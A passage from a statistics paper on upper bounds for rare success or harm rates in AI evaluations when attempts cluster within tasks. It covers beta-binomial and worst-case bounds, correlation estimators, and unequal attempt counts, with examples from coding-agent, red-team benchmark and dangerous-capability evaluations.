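Both corrections use the same intraclass correlation, but when it is 0.3, the upper bound from the effective sample size is more than twice the beta-binomial bound. The effective sample size matches only the variance of the measured success rate, not the probability that every attempt fails.

If mu is 4.6%, then 63.7 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation rho of 0.3, the developer's thousand attempts would all fail only about once in 1,300 evaluations, because 30% of tasks would produce at least one success in fifty attempts. But mu and rho would have the same values if the model never solved 86% of the tasks and solved each of the others a third of the time. Only 14% of tasks would then produce a success, and all thousand attempts would fail about 5% of the time.

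No other distribution with the same mu and rho makes a clean record more likely than this second one. To see why, let c = mu + rho(1 − mu), which is the chance of a second success after a first. Draw the parabola that meets the curve (1 − p)^m at p = 0 and touches it at p = c. The third derivative of the curve is never positive, so the parabola is never below it between 0 and 1. The average height of the parabola depends only on the averages of p_i and p_i², which mu and rho determine. The chance of a clean task can't exceed that average, and it equals it when every p_i is either 0 or c:

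highest chance of a clean task = 1 − (mu/c) × [1 − (1 − c)^m].

Here mu/c is the share of tasks the model can solve at all. If the correlation is 0.3 or more, the model would almost certainly solve such a task at least once in fifty attempts, so the upper bound on this share from the developer's record is 13.9%. The upper bound on mu is then 13.9% of c.

The bound based on the effective sample size is so close to the worst case because both bounds approach roughly 3 × rho/T when there are many attempts per task. It works as a cautious rule of thumb, but its derivation doesn't guarantee that it is cautious, and at correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 the bound is very slightly too low.

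At the other extreme, the model always solves a very small share of tasks and has the same small chance on all the others. With a rho of 0.3 and a mu of 0.42%, it would always solve about one task in 800 and have a 0.3% chance on the rest. A sample of twenty tasks would usually include none of the tasks it always solves, but a thousand attempts would often include a success on one of the others. So even if rho were known to be exactly 0.3, the bound could be anywhere between 0.42% and 4.6%.

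The beta-binomial bound is lower than the worst-case bound because a beta distribution gives every task some chance of success. Under this model, tasks still unsolved after fifty attempts should start to be solved with more, so further failures keep lowering the bound. With 5,000 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial bound would fall from 1.9% to 0.8%, while the worst-case bound would stay at 4.6%. If some tasks might be impossible for the AI model, relying on that reduction is unsafe, and the developer should report both bounds.

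### What happens to the survey formula at zero

Survey statisticians call the effective-sample-size approach the Korn–Graubard method, after a 1998 paper, *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. The method adapts exact binomial intervals to complex surveys, where analysts had been using normal approximations even for small counts. It estimates the design effect from the survey's own results, which is impossible when there are no positive answers because the estimated variance and the variance expected under independence are both zero.

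The US National Center for Health Statistics tells analysts to use the actual sample size whenever the count is zero, and to send the estimate to an official for statistical review (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). For a thousand people in twenty districts, the two-sided 95% interval would end at 0.37%, which is the naive bound under the two-sided convention.

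This fallback does less harm in a household survey than it would in an AI evaluation. At a correlation of 0.05, the one-sided beta-binomial bound for twenty clusters of fifty is 0.60%, twice the naive figure.

For AI evaluations, Kaur recommends reporting the naive bound next to one that allows for clustering, calculated from a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial interval, because that interval requires a whole number of independent trials. This objection is weak when there are no successes, since 1 − 0.05^(1/n) gives an answer for any positive n. Kaur's other reason, that the design effect approximates a variance, is stronger. Generalised estimating equations don't solve the problem either, because they usually estimate uncertainty from differences between clusters, and twenty clusters with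 no successes don't differ. The remaining options are the beta-binomial model with a rho from elsewhere, the worst case for that rho, or the task-level bound.

### The same record as evidence about the twenty tasks

For a fixed-task claim, the naive bound needs no correction. Let p̄ be the average success probability on the twenty tasks. With the tasks fixed, the chance of a clean record is the product of the twenty values of (1 − p_i)^m. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the geometric mean of the numbers 1 − p_i is at most their ordinary average, which is 1 − p̄. Therefore

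chance of a clean record = [(1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_T)]^m ≤ (1 − p̄)^(Tm).

If p̄ were above 0.30%, the right-hand side would be below 5%, so the naive bound on p̄ is valid however unequal the tasks are. However, for the task with the highest true success rate among the twenty, the upper bound is 5.8%, because it rests only on that task's own fifty attempts.

Differences between tasks therefore make it less likely that every attempt will fail when the tasks are fixed, but more likely when they are drawn at random. If a fixed suite has an average success rate of 0.30% and the model can solve only one of its tasks, that task must have a p_i of about 6%, and the developer is certain to try it fifty times. When the developer draws tasks from a class, the sample may not include any solvable ones.

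Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove a more general result for independent trials with unequal success probabilities. At ordinary confidence levels, the one-sided exact binomial upper bound remains valid for the average, except that it is slightly too low when exactly one trial fails. Mattner and Tasto found published papers that missed this exception, a mistake they trace to an unclear remark in Hoeffding (1956). When every trial fails, the bound is also the lowest possible among valid methods whose bounds don't fall as successes increase. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) gives a compact formula for the optimal one-sided intervals at every confidence level.

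### 59 patches on 25 tasks

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. They used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where agents modify real software and automatic tests accept or reject each patch. They tested whether turning off network access during grading would cause the tests to reject patches that had passed before, and had set 3% as the rejection rate that would matter. Turning it off changed the grading conditions for only 59 of the patches they could evaluate, all for software written in Go, and the tests still accepted all 59.

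The 59 patches belonged to 25 tasks. If the patches are independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%. If only the tasks are independent, the upper bound is 11.29%, and it applies to the share of tasks with at least one rejected patch. It also applies to the rejection rate averaged over tasks with equal weight, because a task's rejection rate is at most 1 and is zero if the tests reject none of its patches. The two bounds differ by a factor of only 2.3 because there were about 2.4 patches per task.

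Neither bound excludes a rate of 3%. Ding and colleagues calculate that excluding it would take 99 independent patches without a rejection. If each task counts as one observation, the benchmark has too few tasks, since even no rejections across all 91 Go tasks in their sampling frame would give an upper bound of 3.24%.

Missing data mattered more than clustering in this case. Ding and colleagues had also sampled 13 Go patches that they couldn't evaluate. If all 13 counted as rejections, the bound for patches would rise from 4.95% to 27.17%.

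In a second study, Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents three times each. Only two gave inconsistent verdicts, and both were on the same task. Treating the evaluations as independent gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the rate of inconsistency, while counting tasks instead of evaluations gives 2.35%. Although the count here isn't zero, the example shows how rare events can cluster on a single task.

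*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) has a larger gap. One part of the experiment recorded no events in 141 trials across nine configurations. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 2.65% if the trials are independent and 29.9% if only the configurations are. Earlier drafts presented the 2.65% limit as the main gain from running more trials.

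The experiment also had a preregistered target of an upper limit no higher than 20% with at least ten clusters. Ten clean clusters would have given an upper limit of 27.8% with the same interval, so an experiment with only ten could not have met the precision requirement. Sixteen would have been enough. The paper acknowledges this as a design defect, since the original plan had used the trial-level interval.

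Clusters can also be authors rather than tasks. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting AI-written text, calculates that zero false alarms on 2,995 human-written documents would put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It warns that shared authorship can invalidate this calculation. If a hundred people had written about thirty documents each, the upper bound that allows for any correlation among documents by the same author would be 2.95%.

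### Red-team prompts that come in families

Kaur calculates what can be concluded from a safety benchmark when a model produces no harmful output. The main results assume that trials are approximately independent and have the same harm rate. On that assumption, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing a 1% harm rate below 5%, and AdvBench has 520.

But benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur gives the example of families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, which produces a design effect of 3.4, and notes that clustering always makes a clean result more likely. Kaur doesn't recalculate the main figures for this case. The table does so for 520 prompts, purely as an illustration, since the family size and correlation aren't estimates for AdvBench. The last row compares a harm rate of 0.5% with one of 1%, showing how many times more likely a clean result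 is at the lower rate:

| 520 prompts, no harmful output | Independent | Beta-binomial, rho = 0.1 | Effective sample size, rho = 0.1 | All-or-nothing families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 0.57% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 13% |
| Chance of a clean result if the harm rate is 1% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 21% | 81% |
| Evidence for 0.5% over 1% | 13.7 times | 3.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |

Even this modest correlation would make AdvBench too small to meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%. Under the beta-binomial model, meeting the standard would take about 600 prompts instead of 299. Kaur also concludes, using the comparison in the last row, that a laboratory could claim a tenfold shift in the odds towards safety after a clean run. With this correlation, the shift would be less than fourfold.

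Clustering strengthens Kaur's negative result that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the specified evidence about very rare harms, because it raises the lowest harm rate that a benchmark can usefully test for.

Clustering could make a much larger difference to adaptive red-teaming, where each prompt builds on the last reply and a whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9, and five independent failures multiply them by 9^5, or 59,049. But if the campaigns share a blind spot that makes all five fail whenever one does, the five failures together multiply the odds by only 9. Kaur requires each replication to start again with a different operator or random seed. Changing the seed alone may leave the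 blind spot in place, so a different team with different methods would be safer.

### Milestones with ten failures each

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a dangerous task in which an agent must pass several milestones in order. Evaluators prepare a starting state for each milestone and run the agent from there a few times. The paper calculates how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed a set limit.

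As an example, they use results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support, with 97.5% confidence, a completion risk of at most 1% over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps all its progress after a failure, the results support that bound for only ten attempts.

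The first figure comes from multiplying four small probabilities. Forty runs without a success allow the largest product of the four milestone probabilities when all four are equal, at 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8% each. The chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.006%. In 169 attempts, a streak of four successes can end at any of 166 places, so the chance of at least one streak is at most 166 × 0.006%, or just under 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit from 169 attempts to 185.

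The calculation assumes that, during testing, each run from a prepared state succeeds with that milestone's fixed probability, whatever happened in earlier runs. The milestones can differ in difficulty, and the paper needs no value for rho because the claim concerns one fixed task. The forty failures would count as a single task if used as evidence about dangerous tasks in general.

The second assumption is that in deployment, at every milestone and after any history, the agent's chance of success is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and emphasise that the test runs don't check it. They show that it would fail if a single hidden factor decided every attempt in a campaign. With two milestones and a probability r that the factor is favourable, the agent completes both with probability r instead of r².

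Suppose success in the published example depends entirely on whether the agent finds a workable approach at the start, and each test run is a fresh chance to find one. Forty failures then put the probability of a workable approach below 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. A campaign of just four attempts could complete the task with that probability, so the forty failures would not support the 1% limit for any campaign long enough to finish. Supporting that limit would take 368 runs, all of them failures.

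The prepared states can also cause clustering. Ten runs at a milestone all start from the same state, whereas in deployment an agent may arrive with different files, notes and earlier mistakes. If its success depends entirely on the starting state, the ten runs count as one observation of that milestone. With four failures, one per milestone, each milestone's average success probability could still be as high as 60%, and the chance of passing all four in a row as high as 13%, even with no shared cause between milestones. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

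One run from each of ten different starting states per milestone would also take forty runs. If the starting states were a random sample of those that agents reach in deployment, and the milestones shared no hidden cause, forty failures would again give an upper bound of 0.006% on the chance of passing all four in a row.

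## Can the correlation be estimated when almost every attempt fails?

Failures alone give no information about rho. The usual estimators compare how much results vary within tasks with how much they vary between tasks, and when every attempt fails there is no variation of either kind. A few successes allow an estimate, but a very uncertain one.

### Four estimators

Suppose every task gets m attempts. Let r_i be the measured success rate on task i and r the average over the T tasks. The within-task variance can be estimated as

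within = (1/T) × sum of [m/(m − 1)] × r_i(1 − r_i).

The factor m/(m − 1) is needed because results lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true p_i.

Now let s² be the sample variance of the r_i, with T − 1 as the divisor. Even if all tasks were equally hard, luck would make the r_i differ, and it adds within/m to s² on average. Moment matching subtracts this amount:

between = s² − within/m

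rho = between / (between + within).

Analysis of variance starts from two "mean squares", MSB = m × s² between tasks and MSW = within, and gives

rho = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW).

With equal numbers of attempts, this is the same estimate. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* gives the between-cluster variance as (MSB − MSW)/m, which is s² − within/m in the notation above.

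The Fleiss–Cuzick estimator, which is specific to pass/fail data, uses the total variance r(1 − r) in place of the between-task term:

rho = 1 − within / (r(1 − r)).

The two approaches usually give almost the same answer. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* used both to measure how strongly resistance genes cluster on farms, and the results agreed to two decimal places for all but one position in the gene.

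The fourth method fits the beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood. The model gives the probability of x successes in m attempts at a task as

[number of ways to choose x from m] × B(alpha + x, beta + m − x) / B(alpha, beta),

where B is the beta function. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and searches for the alpha and beta that make the product largest. The estimate of rho is then 1/(alpha + beta + 1).

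There are many estimators besides these four. In *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data*, Ridout, Demétrio and Firth (1999) reviewed those available for pass/fail data, compared them in a large simulation and found several useful.

With few tasks, even a good estimator can be biased. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* reports that the analysis-of-variance estimate tends to be too low. The maximum-likelihood estimate for continuous scores is also biased, and at a correlation of 0.5, keeping that bias within 10% requires about 100 observations, such as five ratings for each of 20 people.

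### No successes

In the running example, every r_i is zero, so s², r(1 − r) and the within-task variance are also zero, and the first three formulas all give 0/0.

Maximum likelihood can't estimate rho from the developer's record either. If mu is zero, the model fails every attempt with certainty, so the record has probability 1 whatever the value of rho. No probability can be higher than 1, so every rho gives the same maximum likelihood when mu is zero. Software may still print an estimate of rho, but it depends on where the search started or stopped.

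For any given success rate mu above zero, a record with no successes is more likely when clustering is strong, as the previous section showed. But the developer doesn't know mu, and a lower mu explains the failures just as well as a higher correlation.

### Three successes

Now suppose that three of the thousand attempts succeed. The estimates depend on where the successes fall:

| Estimate of rho | All three on one task | On three different tasks |
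|---|---|---|
| Fleiss–Cuzick | 0.038 | −0.003 |
| Analysis of variance or moment matching | 0.041 | −0.002 |
| Beta-binomial maximum likelihood | 0.096 | 0 |
| 95% range from the beta-binomial likelihood | 0.005 to 0.94 | 0 to 0.06 |

If all three successes are on one task, then for each of them, 2 of the other 49 attempts at that task also succeeded. The estimated chance of a second success after a first is therefore 2/49, or 4.1%, compared with an overall success rate of 0.3%. The Fleiss–Cuzick estimate of rho is this rise divided by the largest possible rise, from 0.3% to 100%, which gives 0.038. If the three successes are on different tasks, no task has a second success, so the estimated chance is zero. That is below the overall rate, so the estimate of rho is negative.

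Putting these two figures into the design effect would make the thousand attempts equivalent to about 350 and 1,173 independent ones, respectively. The second result can't be taken literally, because attempts that merely share a task don't give more information than independent ones.

The first pattern shows that the tasks differ. If they were all equally hard, three successes would fall on the same task only about once in 420 evaluations. But the pattern barely narrows down how much they differ, because the data are consistent with anything from almost no clustering to almost complete clustering.

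Resampling whole tasks would hide this uncertainty. About 36% of the resampled data sets would leave out the one task with successes, making the estimate 0/0. Nearly all the others would give an estimate between 0.03 and 0.04. An evaluator who discarded the undefined cases would report a very narrow interval around 0.038.

The beta-binomial model rules out a rho much above 0.06 for the second pattern, which makes that pattern seem more informative, but this precision comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose that in some class of tasks, an AI model always solves one in a hundred and has a 0.3% chance on each of the rest, which gives a rho of 0.77. A random sample of twenty tasks would include none of the reliably solved ones 82% of the time, and the results would then look exactly like those from equally hard tasks.

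Medical researchers run into a milder version of this problem. *A cluster feasibility trial to explore the uptake and use of e-cigarettes*, which recruited smokers at homeless centres in Great Britain, planned to estimate the correlation with a logistic mixed model. The sample was too small for the model to converge, so the researchers used the Fleiss–Cuzick formula and got 0.0157. A simple formula nearly always returns a number, but using it doesn't add information to the data. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimates of the correlation are often very imprecise when there are few clusters.

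### A bias that looks like convergence

Some evaluators skip the subtraction of within/m and use s² itself as the between-task variance. The average result is then roughly

uncorrected rho = [rho + (1 − rho)/m] / [1 + (1 − rho)/m],

which is too high, especially with few attempts per task. If the true correlation is zero, the uncorrected figure is about 1/(m + 1). With fifty attempts that is only 0.02, which looks harmless, but it gives a design effect of 1.96. The evaluator would halve the effective sample size because of clustering that doesn't exist.

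Mustahsan and colleagues use the uncorrected formula. They also report how their estimates changed as the number of attempts per question rose from 2 to 64, so the size of the bias can be checked. On GAIA Level 3, their estimate for GPT-4o with web search fell from 0.428 to 0.304. If the last figure is right apart from its own small bias, the true correlation is 0.296, and the formula above predicts the rest of the series:

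| Attempts per question | Predicted from the bias alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.382 |
| 8 | 0.353 | 0.341 |
| 16 | 0.326 | 0.322 |
| 32 | 0.311 | 0.313 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

The bias accounts for the whole fall, and at two attempts the calculation predicts a somewhat larger fall than the one reported. The same calculation is more accurate for the other five series (GPT-5 on all three levels and GPT-4o on the first two), where each prediction for two attempts is within 0.01 of the reported value.

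Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the decline to "regression to the mean" and add that using only a few trials overestimates the variance between questions. They are right about the overestimate, but it is different from regression to the mean, which would make unusually high estimates fall and unusually low ones rise. All six of their series fall because the uncorrected formula is biased upward.

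The bias affects their advice on sample sizes. They conclude that the correlation converges after 8 to 16 attempts on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3, but most of that convergence is the bias shrinking as attempts increase. An evaluator can remove the bias with one subtraction. After this correction, estimates from two attempts per question differ from estimates from 64 by at most 0.015 in five of the six series.

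The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the corrected estimate is 0.20 from two attempts and 0.30 from 64. GPT-4o succeeded only 6.6% of the time, so two attempts at each of 26 questions would produce three or four successes. The correction removes the bias, but an estimate based on so few successes is still imprecise.

### Pilots and estimated design effects

A small pilot works well when a model passes a fair share of its attempts. Zhou and colleagues recovered the correlation to within about 0.1 on average from two or three runs per problem, and the estimated between-task variance was positive in all 2,800 random splits of their data. The variance ceiling was harder to estimate. Two runs gave an average error of about 0.26, when the ceiling typically exceeded 1 by only 0.34. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe such a run as a pilot rather than a measurement.

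The models in the study passed between 31% and 87% of runs. At a success rate of 0.3%, two runs on each of 50 problems would produce no successes at least 74% of the time. If there were exactly one success, the Fleiss–Cuzick estimate would be −0.01, whatever the true correlation.

Even a usable estimate of rho makes an interval less reliable if the evaluator treats it as exact. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, measured this effect by simulation. They drew 10,000 samples from each of 648 artificial populations and tried eight kinds of confidence interval, each with the effective sample size in place of the actual one. In clustered samples, all eight contained the true proportion too rarely when the design effect came from a simple variance estimate. With the true effective sample size, the shortfall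 was rarely serious except for the basic interval that adds and subtracts a margin of error. They conclude that uncertainty about the effective sample size is the main cause of the shortfall.

Korn and Graubard proposed shrinking the effective sample size to reflect the small number of clusters. For twenty tasks with fifty attempts each, this would reduce it by about 12%. Franco and colleagues got better coverage from a simple model that assumes one correlation for the whole population. They concede that the assumption is unrealistic, but it made the estimated design effect less variable, which more than compensated for the possible bias. For a simple sample of clusters, their formula for rho is almost identical to Fleiss–Cuzick.

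Franco and colleagues simulated much easier conditions than the developer's. The true proportions averaged at least 5%, and the correlations were at most 0.25. They also set aside every sample whose estimated variance was zero, which would have excluded the developer's record.

PlasmoGenEpi explains why estimating the design effect from such a record doesn't help. Putting the resulting effective sample size into the usual interval formula reduces it to a formula based on the variance between sites. With no successes, that variance and the width of the interval are both zero, so the missing information has to come from outside the record.

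### Borrowing from easier tasks

The developer could run the same model on easier tasks of the same kind, estimate rho there, and apply it to the twenty hard ones. Medical researchers often borrow correlations this way when they plan a trial. Martin and colleagues offer their figures from British general practices for this purpose, and suggest they may be useful more widely when nothing better exists. They found that planners of earlier trials tended to assume a higher correlation for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, than the one they measured.

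For AI tasks, the difficulty is that rho changes with the success rate. Suppose the log-odds of success follow a normal distribution across tasks, and that harder tasks lower the average log-odds but leave their standard deviation unchanged. The table gives rho on the probability scale for a moderate and a wide spread of difficulty:

| Average success rate | rho, standard deviation 2 | rho, standard deviation 5 |
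|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.38 |

With the moderate spread, a correlation estimated from tasks that the model solves half the time would be about 14 times the true value at a success rate of 0.1%. With the wide spread, it would be less than twice the true value, because the class still contains a few tasks that the model solves reliably.

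It makes more sense to borrow the standard deviation of the log-odds. The developer can then try different averages until the chance of a thousand failures falls to 5%, without choosing a value for rho:

| Spread on the easier tasks | Bound from borrowing rho (beta-binomial) | Bound from borrowing the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 2, rho = 0.39 | 2.5% | 0.57% |
| Standard deviation 5, rho = 0.70 | 5.5% | 2.9% |

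In both rows, borrowing rho gives a conservative bound, but only because the spread is the same on the hard tasks as on the easier ones. If the easier tasks had a standard deviation of 2 and the hard ones 5, borrowing rho would give a bound of 2.5% instead of the correct 2.9%. Borrowing the spread would give 0.57%, a far larger error.

The normal curve is also an assumption about tasks the developer has never seen solved. In the earlier example with two levels of difficulty, rho almost vanished when every task's odds fell by a factor of a thousand. Under a wide normal distribution, rho doesn't collapse like this, because the distribution always includes some much easier tasks. The developer can't tell from results on an easy suite which distribution fits the hard one.

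Borrowing an estimate of the correlation from another suite of equally hard tasks would avoid some of these problems, provided the model sometimes succeeds on that suite. On the banking tasks, some models with similar success rates had very different correlations, so borrowing an estimate from another model is riskier than borrowing one from the same model on easier tasks.

### Putting a prior on rho

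A Bayesian analysis replaces a single borrowed value of the correlation, rho, with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the results come in. The final interval then reflects uncertainty about rho as well as chance variation in the runs. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* uses this approach to plan medical trials, where reliable estimates of rho are hard to get. It combines expert judgement with a hierarchical model of the correlation.

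DRpower, PlasmoGenEpi's software for malaria surveys across several sites, also puts a prior on the correlation, which helps when few people at any site test positive. But a prior that suits malaria sites would be a poor choice for AI tasks, where the published correlations are much higher than in most surveys.

Zhang and Martinez use a broader prior for repeated verdicts by AI graders, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2. It is centred on 0.5 and puts 95% of its weight between about 0.09 and 0.91. Their graders gave plenty of both verdicts, so the data could narrow this range, but the correlation was still hard to estimate. They prove that three verdicts per answer are enough to identify a grader's error rates if rho is known, but that an unknown rho raises the number to five in almost all cases.

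With a thousand failures, the analysis needs a prior on mu as well as on rho, and the two interact. Suppose the developer considers every average success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the probability of a thousand failures is 1/21 if rho is 1 and 1/1,001 if rho is 0, so the record seems to favour complete clustering by 48 to 1. If the developer instead considers only rates between 0 and 0.01%, all equally likely, the same record favours complete clustering by just 1.05 to 1.

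So the software's estimate of the correlation may seem to come from the data when it mostly reflects the two priors. A developer who uses this method should publish both priors and show how the bound changes under others. A hierarchical model that also includes easier suites, or other AI models that sometimes succeed, uses data on the spread of difficulty, but the developer still has to assume that the hard tasks resemble the rest.

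### Reporting a range, or avoiding rho

The developer can also report the bound for several values of rho instead of choosing one. The correlations found in AI evaluations so far run from 0.12 to 0.96. Over that range, the beta-binomial bound for a thousand failures on twenty tasks rises from 0.96% to 12.0%.

This range is too wide to settle much, but it shows which claims depend on the assumed correlation. A safety argument that needs the success rate to be below 15% holds at every correlation, while one that needs it below 0.5% fails even at the lowest published value. A claim that the rate is below 3% depends on a correlation the developer hasn't measured, so the developer has to defend the assumption openly. As before, the worst-case bounds should appear next to these beta-binomial figures.

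The task-level bound of 13.9% doesn't require an estimate of rho. It is only slightly higher than the top of the range, so a developer with no good evidence about the correlation gives up little by using it as the main figure. The developer can then report the smaller bounds next to it, each with the correlation it assumes.

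## What changes when tasks get different numbers of attempts or different weights?

The calculations so far gave every task the same number of attempts, but in real evaluations the number often varies. Long tasks cost more, so evaluators may run them less often, and crashes or time limits can remove some planned runs. Some evaluators vary the number on purpose. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends extra attempts at difficult problems, because a few failures aren't enough to tell an impossible problem from one the model would solve within a thousand attempts. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts, this approach reduced the mean squared error of the forecast from 0.000017 to 0.000006, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. It helps little when most problems are hard, because there are few easy problems to take attempts from.

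Evaluators can also decide when to stop based on the results so far. UK AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for the Inspect framework, explains how to skip a question's remaining runs once the model has consistently passed or failed it.

Giving tasks different numbers of attempts can make the measured success rate less precise. It can also bias the rate if the number of attempts is related to task difficulty.

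### The pooled success rate

Let m_i be the number of attempts at task i, so that N is the sum of the m_i. The pooled rate divides all successes by N. Each attempt at task i shares its task with m_i − 1 others, so the number of ordered pairs within tasks is the sum of m_i(m_i − 1), or the sum of m_i² minus N. Using this count in the earlier derivation gives

design effect of the pooled rate = 1 + (sum of m_i² / N − 1)rho.

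This is the equal-attempt formula with m replaced by the sum of m_i² divided by N. That ratio is what one would get, on average, by picking an attempt at random and counting the attempts at its task. It exceeds the ordinary mean because heavily tested tasks contribute more attempts to pick from. If m̄ is the mean of the m_i and CV their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), the formula becomes

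design effect of the pooled rate = 1 + [m̄(1 + CV²) − 1]rho.

Suppose the developer makes 95 attempts at each of ten tasks and five at each of the other ten. The total is still 1,000 and the mean is still 50, but the standard deviation is 45. CV is therefore 0.9, and m̄(1 + CV²) is 90.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 45.75 and the effective sample size is 21.9, compared with 39.2 for fifty attempts at every task.

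An evaluator who put the mean of 50 into the simple formula would get 39.2 for the unequal design too. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn against this shortcut and recommend a correction when CV is above 0.23. At that threshold, m̄(1 + CV²) is about 5% larger than the mean.

### Equal weights and best weights

The developer could instead calculate a success rate for each task and average the twenty rates. The rate for task i has variance V × [rho + (1 − rho)/m_i], and the tasks are independent, so

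variance of the equal-weight average = (V/T²) × sum of [rho + (1 − rho)/m_i].

In the example, this gives an effective sample size of 36.2. Pooling does worse because it puts 95% of the weight on half the tasks.

A weighted average is most precise when each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the rate it multiplies. The best weights are therefore proportional to

m_i / (1 + (m_i − 1)rho).

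This expression is also the effective sample size of a single task, and its sum over tasks is the effective sample size of the whole evaluation. At a correlation of 0.5, 95 attempts at a task are equivalent to 1.98 independent observations and five attempts to 1.67, so the twenty tasks together have an effective sample size of 36.5.

When rho is 0, the best weight is m_i and the best average is the pooled rate. When rho is 1, every weight is 1 and the best average weights tasks equally:

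| Effective sample size | rho = 0 | rho = 0.05 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.7 | rho = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 1,000 | 183 | 21.9 | 15.7 | 11.0 |
| Equal task weights | 190 | 133 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 20 |
| Best weights | 1,000 | 208 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 20 |
| Fifty attempts at every task | 1,000 | 290 | 39.2 | 28.3 | 20 |

Equal weights beat pooling in this example at any correlation above about 0.095, and every published value reported earlier is above that. The best weights do slightly better, but they require a value for rho. Medical statisticians have more reason to use them, because the correlations they work with are small. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* describes a comparison by Kerry and Bland in which these weights required the smallest sample.

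*Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes* (2006) simulated trials where a fifth of the clusters supplied four fifths of the patients. With ten clusters per arm and a correlation of 0.02, this imbalance lowered the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to 62%, while moderate imbalance made almost no difference. Severe imbalance did more harm at higher correlations, but the paper tested no correlation above 0.10. At the still higher correlations typical of AI evaluations, severe imbalance does less harm. With the developer's average of fifty attempts and the best weights, the same imbalance would reduce the effective sample size by 36% at a correlation of 0.02 but only 4% at 0.5, because at 0.5 a dozen attempts give almost as much information about a task as two hundred.

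All these formulas assume that m_i is unrelated to p_i. Suppose the model solves ten easy tasks half the time and never solves ten hard ones, so its average is 25%. If the developer plans 95 attempts at each hard task and five at each easy one, the pooled rate will be about 2.5%. Even the best weights would give about 21%, since they favour the tasks with more attempts. The equal-weight average is the only one of the three that remains unbiased, and it loses little precision at high correlations, so it is the best default.

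### Weighting by difficulty or threat

Evaluators sometimes want unequal weights, for instance because a few tasks resemble a real attack more closely than the rest. Survey statisticians have a similar need. A survey that interviews one person per household reaches people in large households too rarely, so statisticians give their answers more weight. Kish measured the resulting loss of precision with a separate design effect:

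weighting effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²,

where n is the number of observations. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* writes the same quantity as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights.

In 1987, Kish proposed multiplying this by the design effect for clustering:

total design effect = weighting effect × [1 + (b − 1)rho],

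with b as the average number of observations per cluster. Suppose the developer makes fifty attempts at every task and gives the five most threatening tasks three times the weight of the other fifteen. The weighting effect is 1.33, so at a correlation of 0.5 the total design effect is 1.33 × 25.5, or 34. The effective sample size falls from 39.2 to 29.4, as if the suite had only 15 tasks. With ten times the weight on those five tasks, it would fall to 16.1, as if there were about eight.

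Gabler and colleagues derived the product formula from a statistical model and found that b should really be

b* = (sum over tasks of the squared total weight of each task's attempts) / (sum over attempts of the squared weights).

Kish's version is exact when every task has m attempts and all attempts at a task have the same weight, because b* is then m. With unequal numbers of attempts, it can be too low or too high. Suppose two tasks have 95 and five attempts. For the pooled rate, Kish's version is too low because it uses the mean number of attempts, 50, whereas b* is 90.5. If the tasks are weighted equally, each attempt has weight 1/m_i, the weighting effect is 5.26 and b* is only 9.5. Kish's version then gives a design effect of 134, but the true value is 27.6.

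Gabler and colleagues call Kish's formula conservative, but their proof uses a weighted average of the cluster sizes instead of the plain average. The two averages are equal if all clusters are the same size. An evaluator whose tasks have different numbers of attempts should use b* or calculate the variance directly from the task rates.

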